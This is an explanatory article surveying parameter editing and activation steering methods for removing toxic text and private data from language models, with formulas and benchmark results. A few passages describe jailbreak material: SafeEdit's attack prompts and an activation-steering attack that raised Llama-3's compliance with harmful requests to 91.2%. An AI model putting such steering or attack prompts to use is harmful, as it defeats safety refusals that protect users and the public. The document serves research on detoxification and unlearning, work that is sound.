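# Representation editing and parameter editing for removing toxic or private content from language models

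## Toxic text, private data and the two places to intervene

Representation editing and parameter editing are two families of methods for changing a language model's behaviour after training. Parameter editing makes a targeted change to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and aims to alter one behaviour or stored item while leaving the rest alone. Representation editing targets the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. Researchers have tried both to stop models from producing toxic text or revealing personal data from their training sets.

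Language models pick up both toxic and private content from their training text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found a significant amount of offensive material in the web pages on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, an early language model. Developers could filter out such text and train again, but in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) call this impractical because the datasets are so large. Changing the finished model takes less computation. Knowledge editing changes particular facts or behaviours in a trained model, mostly through parameter editing. It overlaps with machine unlearning, which removes specific knowledge from a trained model. Operators also have a legal duty to erase personal data on request, for which Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, cite Article 17 of the EU's General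 Data Protection Regulation and the California Delete Act.

### Weights and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model looks up in a table. Every layer then adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token.

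Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun it refers to. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. With x for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the two steps are:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

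x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The feed-forward block matters most for editing, because it splits into parts that researchers can inspect one at a time. Its output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The key vectors kᵢ and value vectors vᵢ are weights, so they stay the same whatever the user types. The coefficient mᵢ is an activation, which the model computes for each input by comparing x with the key and passing the result through a simple function σ. A value vector that promotes insults therefore has no effect until an input makes its coefficient large. To remove the insults, an engineer can change the key or the value (parameter editing), or leave all the weights alone and alter the residual stream while the model runs (activation steering).

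Lee and colleagues found such vectors in GPT2-medium. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the residual stream using about 560,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments. They then looked for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these raised the probability of swear words and slurs, and others raised the probability of words like "idiots" and "disgrace". The researchers then subtracted the probe's direction from the last layer during generation, without changing any weights. The toxicity score on 1,199 difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.56.

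### A way of behaving and a single item

Toxicity is a broad pattern of behaviour. Nobody could list every sentence that a detoxified model must not write, and the vectors that Lee and colleagues found sit in several layers and promote different kinds of abuse. A memorised telephone number, by contrast, has one correct value, so a tester can search the output for that exact string.

That difference changes what counts as success. The K-Bench test set contains 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, a home address, an occupation and an employer. The task is to remove the details of 1,000 of them from a model and keep those of the other 4,000. A method fails if it stops the model from giving anyone's date of birth, although it would be welcome if it stopped the model from producing any insults.

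The difference between toxic text and private data also affects which tools fit. Activation steering usually takes its direction from the contrast between two sets of texts. Toxic and harmless comments supply that contrast in bulk, but one person's address does not obviously supply any. The methods in K-Bench that fit a direction or a detector learn from 200 people to forget and 200 to keep, and Yu and colleagues then test them on different people. Such a method can learn at best a general marker of who belongs to the group to forget, not the address itself.

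Personal data may also be outside the weights, in the prompt or in a database that the model searches. Parameter editing cannot remove those copies.

### Two meanings of detoxification

Researchers use "detoxification" for two different tasks. In the older one, the model continues a piece of text and the tester checks whether the continuation is offensive. Gehman and colleagues built the standard test by taking 100,000 sentences from web text, spread evenly over four bands of toxicity, and cutting each in half. The model receives the opening half and writes 25 continuations. Perspective API, an automated classifier, estimates the probability that each is "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment". Researchers then report the highest score among the 25, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. For the small version of GPT-2,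 that share was 88% on toxic openings and 48% on harmless ones.

The classifier is imperfect. The researchers' own judgments agreed with it on 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2, compared with 88% for human writing. Gehman and colleagues also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English.

In the newer task, the model receives a harmful request and should refuse. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeEdit, which combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, wordings designed to keep a model from refusing. Its main score, defence success, is the percentage of replies that a trained classifier marks as safe. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. Its score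 is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that elicit the behaviour, so lower is better.

The two sorts of score can't be converted into each other. A classifier that looks for rudeness would rate a polite guide to breaking into a cash machine as non-toxic, while SafeEdit would count the same reply as a failure. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) treated toxicity and safety as separate subjects. They left parameter editing out of their experiments on the ground that it mainly targets toxic content, which lay outside their focus on safety.

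Even results on harmful requests alone are hard to compare across papers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model may generate during the test could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under the word-matching scores common in earlier work, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Si and colleagues later ran HarmBench prompts but scored the responses by matching typical refusal phrases, so their figures are not directly comparable with the original HarmBench figures.

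### Three kinds of method

Surveys tend to sort methods into two groups. Si and colleagues divide internal methods into activation editing and parameter editing. Yu and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those that update weights and those that intervene while the model runs. Circuit breaking has features of both groups. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations on harmful content turn away from their original direction while those on harmless content stay the same. The training goal concerns activations, but the training changes weights, in small added matrices called adapters, and the model then runs with no further intervention.

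| Kind of method | What changes | When | What the change aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter editing | Chosen weights | Once, before use | The output, or a direction in the weights |
| Activation steering | Activations | Every time the model runs | Activations |
| Circuit breaking and similar training | Weights, often in adapters | Once, before use | Activations |

The terms "representation" and "parameter" therefore don't divide the methods cleanly, because the first names the target of a change and the second names its location. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) met the same difficulty when classifying 48 techniques in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. They placed each technique on several independent scales, including what it changes and how long the change lasts, because a single scale forces arbitrary placements.

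The label matters because readers can reach opposite conclusions about which family works, depending on which one they assign RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) to. This forerunner of circuit breaking trains weights so that activations on hazardous text move towards a random direction. Deeb and Roger test it as an unlearning method beside others that act only on the model's output, while Zou and colleagues describe it as representation engineering. Most results for circuit breaking so far concern harmful requests. Zou and colleagues name private information as a possible use, but their main experiments concern harmful output and harmful actions.

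### Suppression and deletion

A model can stop producing certain content while keeping everything it needs to produce it. Lee and colleagues showed this for DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. DPO lowered GPT2-medium's toxicity score to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors barely changed, and every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, where 1 means the same direction. Many tiny changes together shifted the residual stream, which kept the toxic vectors' coefficients low. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic behaviour back by reactivating these vectors.

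Deletion of a stored fact can be defined exactly. Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the unlearned weights U(θ) carry no information about the answer Y, or I(U(θ); Y) = 0. For example, if the fact is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the weights after unlearning must be the same, apart from chance, as they would have been had the true answer been the other year. The definition suits facts that nobody could guess, such as telephone numbers. Toxicity has no single answer Y, so "deleting" it can only mean removing the components that produce toxic text or stopping them from producing it.

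Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They apply an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining cannot teach the held-out facts, so any that return must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The attack recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy on knowledge from the original training. This held for every method they tried, including RMU, when the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. They also warn that a method may look more robust than it is when tested on facts added by later fine-tuning. Benchmarks about invented people have to add their facts this way.

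Editing weights therefore does not guarantee deletion. Wang and colleagues claim somewhat more for DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), which retrains one matrix in the layer where safe and unsafe replies differ most. They report that ordinary fine-tuning and DPO shift the activations flowing into this "toxic region", while DINM does not, and that DINM lowers the region's own toxicity, as measured by a probe, by 2.72%. DINM cannot shift those activations because it changes nothing upstream of the matrix, and a 2.72% reduction is small for a claim to "erase" toxicity. Wang and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

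### What a study has to measure

The obvious measure of removal is how often the model still produces the toxic text or private item on the prompts the method was built for, but this gives little information on its own.

The next test is whether an edit generalises to other prompts. Wang and colleagues edited Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat with a fine-tuning method called FT-L and got safe replies to 97.70% of the prompts used for the edits. When they changed both the harmful question and the attack wording, the figure was 38.81%. For private data, the equivalent test is to ask for the data in another way or to look for it outside the final answer. Yu and colleagues also search a model's written reasoning, its calls to outside tools and the results of those calls.

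Utility is how well an edited model retains the knowledge and abilities it was not meant to lose. Testers measure it with general question answering, summarisation or perplexity. For private data, they check whether the model still knows details about people it was not meant to forget. Editing can also make a model too cautious. After some edits, Mistral-7B apologised when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

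Degeneration, the collapse of the output into repetition or nonsense, should be counted separately because it can look like success on the removal score. In a control experiment for K-Bench, Yu and colleagues loaded an adapter that had never seen the secrets under test. The model could no longer follow the format it needed for using tools and broke off on 92.8% of queries, and the measured leak rate was zero. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found the same problem with harmful requests, where a reply that only repeats the word "Car" counts as safe. They call this pseudo-detoxification, and they report the combined total of unsafe and repetitive replies as failures.

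## How parameter edits rewrite stored associations

Researchers developed the best-known parameter edits to correct facts, such as the name of a country's president, and later used them to remove private data and harmful replies. These edits treat one matrix in a feed-forward block as a memory and compute a small change to it. The calculation includes a term to preserve everything the model should keep, and this term directly opposes removal.

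### A weight matrix as a memory

If the value vectors v₁, …, vₙ of a feed-forward block are the columns of a matrix W, and their coefficients m₁, …, mₙ form a vector k, then the block's weighted sum is the product Wk. In work on editing, k is called the key and Wk the value it retrieves. "Key" here means the whole list of coefficients, not the separate key vectors from which the model computes them. When the model processes "Space Needle", k encodes the landmark and Wk encodes things the model has learned about it, such as its location in Seattle.

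A single matrix W can store many key-value pairs. If the keys are the columns of K and the values are the columns of V, the best W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a matrix is called a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from the 1970s. The editing methods assume that ordinary training leaves a language model's matrices close to this solution, even though nobody fits them to a list of pairs.

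### ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this view to build ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Using a technique called causal tracing, they ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. In further noisy runs, they restored one activation at a time to its original value to see which ones brought back the right answer.

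Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues chose to edit a feed-forward matrix in the middle layers.

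To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k* and a new value v*. It computes k* by averaging the keys at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. It then uses gradient descent to find v*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the vector replaces the block's output at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing. ROME has not yet changed any weights at this point.

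The last step changes the matrix so that it produces this activation by itself. The new matrix Ŵ minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ over the existing pairs, on the strict condition that Ŵk* = v*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is KKᵀ, which measures how strongly the existing keys use each direction. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ shrinks its components in the directions those keys use most, which limits the effect on other facts. The added matrix has rank one (it is one column times one row), which gives the method its name.

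### The MEMIT formula

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT replaces ROME's strict condition with the best compromise between fitting the old pairs and fitting the new ones.

Let K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values to preserve, and K* and V* those to write. If W already minimises the error on the old pairs, the standard least-squares condition gives

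WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix W + Δ should minimise the error on both sets together:

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K* − V*‖²

The same condition, now applied to both sets, is

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V*K*ᵀ

Subtracting the condition for the old pairs removes V₀ and leaves

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ) = (V* − WK*)K*ᵀ

With C for K₀K₀ᵀ, the update is

**Δ = (V* − WK*)K*ᵀ(C + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹**

The bracket V* − WK* is the gap between the values the editor wants and those the matrix now returns. The remaining factors set how much of that gap the edit closes and how strongly the change affects other keys. The formula no longer contains V₀, which helps because nobody has a list of everything a model has stored. It still needs C, which Meng and colleagues estimate by averaging kkᵀ over 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplying the result by λ, a number the user chooses.

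MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the residual-stream vector that should appear after layer 8. The update to layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, the update to layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is left, and so on up to layer 8. MEMIT must recompute the keys after each step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

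*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective that combines preservation and memorisation. ROME enforces each new association exactly, while MEMIT allows some error and works better for large numbers of edits. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of them with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME.

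### A worked example

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which maps every key to itself. The editor wants the key k* = (1, 0) to map to v* = (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The gap v* − Wk* is (−1, 1).

In the first case, C = I. Then C + k*k*ᵀ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, its inverse has 0.5 and 1, and k*ᵀ times that inverse is (0.5, 0), so the update Δ has rows (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). The edited matrix maps k* to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

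Setting C = 0.1·I gives the old pairs a tenth of the weight. The diagonal becomes 1.1 and 0.1, the factor 0.5 becomes 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the output is about (0.09, 0.91). The edit now nearly succeeds, but it also causes larger changes in the outputs for other keys that overlap with k*. The last column of the table shows this for the key (0.6, 0.8), which should still return (0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | Output for k* (target: 0, 1) | Output for the neighbour (0.6, 0.8) |
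|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| MEMIT, C = I | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.1) |
| MEMIT, C = 0.1·I | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 1.35) |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |

For a single pair in a single layer, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. With C = I, s is 1 and MEMIT makes half of ROME's change. With C = 0.1·I, s is 10 and it makes ten elevenths of the change. No choice of C completely removes one association while completely preserving another whose key overlaps with it. Only a key orthogonal to k*, here (0, 1), keeps the same output under all of these edits.

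Meng and colleagues measured the same conflict in GPT-J by varying λ. As λ rose, the model kept more of its correct answers about similar subjects and wrote more fluently, but fewer edits succeeded. The combined score peaked at a λ of about 10,000. The value that works depends on the model. Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

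C also describes only the average Wikipedia key, so it weakly protects a rare fact whose key is close to an edited one. After the 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J assigned the correct answer about similar subjects the higher probability 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a continuous decline on the same kind of question when MEMIT edits GPT-J one fact after another.

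### From replacing a fact to removing one

The formula requires a new value V*, so an engineer who wants to remove an item has to decide what the model should produce in its place. For private data, the replacement can be a dummy. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) uses MEMIT's formula to replace memorised email addresses with mail@domain.com. For harmful requests, the replacement is a refusal. An engineer can also lower the probability of the true answer without naming a replacement, but this does not determine what the model will say instead.

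Replacing a stored value is riskier when the aim is to remove content than when it is to update a fact. In the example with C = I, half of the old value remains in the output. A factual edit succeeds if the new president's name becomes more likely than the old one, but a telephone number that is now the second most likely answer may still appear when the model samples its reply at random.

An edit also covers only the keys it was computed for. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts. By the same logic, an edit that stops a model from giving a person's number when prompted with their name may not stop it from giving the name when prompted with the number.

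The preservation term can also conflict with the edit. Ruzzetti and colleagues observe that the keys for memorised data are already among the old keys, since the model saw those passages in training. In principle, C therefore protects the pair that the edit should remove. This probably matters little in practice, because C is estimated from a random sample of Wikipedia, and one address hardly affects that estimate.

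### Why toxicity needs a different edit

ROME and MEMIT require a subject, a relation and an object. They read the key at the subject's last token and use the object to determine what value to look for. A harmful request wrapped in an attack prompt may be several sentences long with no clear subject, and the harm in the reply comes from its overall meaning, not from a particular word. Wang and colleagues therefore left both methods out of their detoxification experiments.

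Another phrase can sometimes stand in for the subject. *CounterMoral* (2026) describes using ROME to edit moral judgements, with the key read at the last token of the phrase that names an action. This works for short statements about one action, but someone still has to pick out the phrase. Methods such as ProFS and Model Surgery avoid this step by editing weights along a direction associated with toxicity.

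DINM, which Wang and colleagues designed for harmful requests, keeps the idea of editing one feed-forward matrix but needs no subject. It starts from a single example, made up of an attack prompt, an unsafe reply and a safe reply, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the safe reply and on the unsafe reply, and record the residual stream after every layer.
2. Compute the distance ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖ between the two at each layer, and select the layer where it is largest. Wang and colleagues call this the toxic layer.
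3. Freeze all the weights except the second matrix of that layer's feed-forward block, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits.
4. Train that matrix for a few steps to minimise a loss with two parts, L = c·L_edit + L_keep.

L_edit is the negative log-probability of the safe reply to the attack prompt, so it falls as a refusal becomes more likely. L_keep measures how far the edited model's predicted probabilities drift from the original's on an unrelated, harmless question. The constant c balances the two terms, as λ does in MEMIT, but a larger c favours the edit while a larger λ favours preservation. DINM has no closed formula and uses gradient descent instead. L_keep directly protects only the knowledge that the harmless question involves.

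The protection from L_keep seems to have been weak. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the average scores for defence and for general ability moved by less than two points on both of their models. DINM as published also combines the weight edit with a prompt, adding a fixed instruction to the end of every user's query that tells the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. Without the weight edit, this instruction raised the average share of safe replies from LLaMA2-7B-Chat from about 44% to 65%, compared with 89% for the full method.

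### Does locating a fact show where to edit?

ROME, MEMIT and DINM all begin by locating where in the model to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this step helps. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer carried each fact, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time.

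Edits did not work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect, although they should have if tracing finds the right place to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tested fact erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer and so comes closest to removing private data. Across all their editing tasks and methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation.

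ROME wrote the new answer successfully at every layer tested except the last, with average scores above 96%. The proposed explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do.

Other experiments offer some support for localisation. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that edits to late feed-forward layers, where tracing shows little effect, worked considerably worse than edits to the layers identified by tracing. When Wang and colleagues replaced DINM's chosen layer with a random one, average defence fell from 96.55% to 67.88% on Mistral-7B and from 88.59% to 80.26% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

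These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who agree that the choice of layer matters a great deal but dispute that tracing a particular fact shows which layer to edit. A random layer is also a weak baseline for DINM. A fairer test would compare its search with one fixed layer that had worked well on other prompts. The tracing experiments neither confirm nor refute DINM's search, because it measures the distance between two replies rather than a causal effect.

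Newer evidence supports a middle position. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 facts to three models by ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one location at a time. For LLaMA3-8B, this took 160 trials, covering five choices of component in each of 32 layers. Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the edited questions, but the side effects varied much more. Tuning early layers worked best for applying the new fact to reworded questions, while tuning later layers did less damage to general abilities. The best overall location was in layer 22 for LLaMA3-8B, layer 23 for Mistral-7B and layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues found these locations by trying them all, and could not have predicted the best location in one model from the best in another.

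In response to the doubt, Ruzzetti and colleagues edit every layer in proportion to its estimated contribution to the private item, instead of searching for a few special layers.

The findings of Hase and colleagues also raise a problem for removal, because if an edit in layer 6 can override a fact that later layers carry, the original fact may remain in weights the edit did not change. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts about simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for long memorised passages or larger models.

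### Does apparent success rest on shortcuts?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that an edit may link a name to an answer without teaching the model what the sentence means. They add that the usual tests cannot detect this because they include no questions to which the new answer would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested how models edited with MEMIT and eight related methods handle negation, using 2,000 edits per dataset. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model edited this way should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On one standard set of false facts, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the plain questions and 69.4% of the negated ones. When they edited the model with negated sentences instead,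 it still gave the answer those sentences ruled out to 81.5% of the plain questions.

ROME's design helps explain this. This type of transformer processes text from left to right, so the activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". An edit that acts only at that token therefore produces the same altered vector in both sentences. Any difference has to arise later, when the model combines that vector with the words that follow.

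In a second test, the edited model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that the old fact still influenced the model's judgement.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four of their datasets, but their figures are more mixed. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions, compared with 65% to 78% of the plain ones. That is roughly what a sound edit should produce, although editing with negated sentences still went wrong there. The main results also don't show how an unedited model answers negated questions about facts it already knows, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from editing and how much from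 a general weakness with the word "not". Liu and colleagues say only that shortcuts are likely, and that passing their tests would not prove an edit sound.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. A model that mentions mail@domain.com after "Her address is not" has made a mistake but revealed no private information. The result of the true-or-false test is more worrying for privacy, because an edited model might stop writing a person's address but still confirm it when someone supplies it. A test that only searches the output for the address would miss this.

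For harmful requests, the corresponding shortcut would be to apologise whatever the question. Liu and colleagues did not test DINM, but Wang and colleagues saw needless refusals in Mistral-7B after DINM edits, which fits that description. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusals to overfitting, saying that the edited model copies the form of the one safe reply it learned from.

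## How representation methods alter a model's activations

Representation methods start from the activations that appear when a model handles toxic or private text and shift them, whereas parameter edits such as ROME and DINM start by choosing which weights to change. The representation methods that need the least computation average a few hundred recorded activations and involve no training, while circuit breaking trains adapters in about two thirds of a model's layers.

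### Steering with a difference of means

The simplest form of activation steering needs two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as toxic comments and polite ones. An engineer runs the unmodified model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer l, and averages the recordings within each set. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h on toxic texts) − mean(h on polite texts)

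When the model later writes a reply, a few lines of added code replace the residual stream at layer l with

h′ = h + αv

A negative steering strength α moves the activation away from the toxic average, and all later layers process the altered vector. The weights don't change, so the engineer can turn the intervention off at any time. But steering requires access to the model's internal state, which customers who can only send prompts don't have.

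The contrast between the two sets matters because most of what toxic comments have in common is also true of other text. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this for positive and negative sentences in two of Google's Gemma models. The ten strongest directions in the activations captured at least 95% of the difference-of-means vector when computed from both sets together, but only about 10% when computed from either set alone.

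A single vector only crudely summarizes a concept that people express in many ways, and adding it can move the activation to a region where the model no longer writes sensible text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues replace the vector with a matrix called a conceptor. Let R be the average of hhᵀ over the activations h recorded from both sets of texts, the same kind of statistic that MEMIT uses for its keys. The conceptor is R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹, where the user chooses the number a. It multiplies an activation's component along each main direction of R by σ/(σ + a⁻²), where σ is the strength of that direction in the recorded activations. With a = 1, the component keeps 90% of its size when σ = 9 and 9% when σ = 0.1.

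In tests on sentiment, political leaning and depression, 13% of outputs were degenerate with conceptors, compared with 58% with methods that add a vector. The tests did not cover toxicity, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters. Still, the results show that simple addition can often fail when the settings are wrong.

### Representation engineering

Activation Addition, one of the earliest steering methods, computes its steering vector as the difference between activations on individual prompts. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more systematic way to find directions in activation space, and used those directions to monitor and control models. They call the procedure Linear Artificial Tomography, after the brain scans that inspired it.

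The procedure begins with a template that makes the model attend to the concept. For a concept such as truthfulness, the template is "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following", then a text, then "The amount of [concept] is". The researchers record the activation at the last token, just before the model gives its assessment. For a behaviour such as lying, they give the model the same task under two instructions, one that calls for the behaviour and one that doesn't, and record the activation at every token of each reply.

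The researchers then pair up the recordings, subtract one from the other in each pair, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, which becomes the "reading vector". For behaviours, they first flip the sign of every other difference, because standard PCA subtracts the average and would otherwise discard the shift that all the pairs share. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. PCA needs no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the direction means "more truthful", so the researchers use a few labelled examples to settle the sign and choose the layer.

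Representation methods monitor a model by taking the dot product of the reading vector with each new activation. They control the model by combining the vector v with the activation h in one of three ways. The table applies each one to three activations, with v = (1, 0). The first coordinate is the amount of the concept, and the second stands for everything else.

| Operation | (3, 4), strong | (0.5, 4), weak | (−1, 4), opposite |
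|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3v | (0, 4) | (−2.5, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Project out: h − (h·v)v/‖v‖² | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Amplify: h + sign(h·v)v | (4, 4) | (1.5, 4) | (−2, 4) |

Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, whether it is harmless or toxic. Projection removes only as much of the concept as each activation contains. In its basic form it has no strength setting, but it can't push an activation past neutral. The amplifying operation pushes each activation further in whichever direction it already leans.

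A reading vector shifts activations in the same direction for every input, which Zou and colleagues consider a weakness. Their stronger alternative, the contrast vector, is different for each input. The model processes the user's text twice with opposite instructions, and the difference between the two sets of activations becomes the steering vector. When the engineer changes several layers, the contrast has to be recomputed layer by layer, because changing an early layer alters the activations in all later ones. This adds computation to every reply.

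To avoid that cost, they train the effect into the weights with a method called LoRRA (Low-Rank Representation Adaptation). It attaches adapters to the attention blocks. Training then brings the adapted model's activations on the reply close to a target:

target = h + αv_contrast + βv_reading

Here h is the original model's activation, and the reading vector is optional. After training, the engineer can merge the adapters into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed. Circuit breaking builds directly on LoRRA.

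Zou and colleagues point out that a direction can predict a concept well without controlling it. A direction learned by a probe may reflect something that accompanies toxic text without causing it, so only an intervention can show that the direction has an effect.

The same tools can make a model more harmful. In their later paper on circuit breaking, Zou and colleagues applied PCA to pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and added the resulting directions to ten middle layers, scaled by 1.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.65 for Mistral-7B. The attack raised Llama-3's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 12.4% to 91.2%.

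### Changing only some activations

Ordinary steering acts on harmless requests too, and researchers have often neglected to measure the damage. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 training-free methods, 11 of which edit activations directly. The original papers tested only four of those 11 to see whether the model began refusing harmless requests. One way to avoid steering on harmless requests is to add a gate, a classifier that uses the activation to decide whether to intervene.

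Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, built a gate for editing facts. Their example is an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Doncic to the Lakers, after which an overfitted model answers "Lakers" even when asked who he plays with. REACT records activations on 512 pairs of prompts, condenses them with PCA, and passes the result through a small trained layer to get a direction r. It then applies

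h′ = h + α·sign(h·r)·r, if Φ(h) > 0.5

and otherwise leaves h alone. Φ is the gate, which compares activations with and without the edited fact in the prompt. Outside the gate, this is the amplifying operation from the table above. The user doesn't choose α, because training finds it together with the small layer. The loss has one part that rewards the new answer and one that penalises changes to unrelated answers, like the loss in DINM.

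A gate shifts part of the difficulty from finding a good steering vector to building a classifier that detects when to apply it. If the classifier misses a reworded request for someone's address, the model responds as it would without steering. If the classifier flags too many requests, the method behaves like ungated steering.

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) goes further and stores a separate replacement for each item. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed it for correcting a deployed model hundreds or thousands of times in a row. GRACE attaches a table, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry has a key kᵢ, which is a saved activation from the layer below, a value vᵢ, which is the vector to substitute, and a radius εᵢ. When a new activation h arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key and applies this rule:

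layer output = vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and the layer's normal output otherwise

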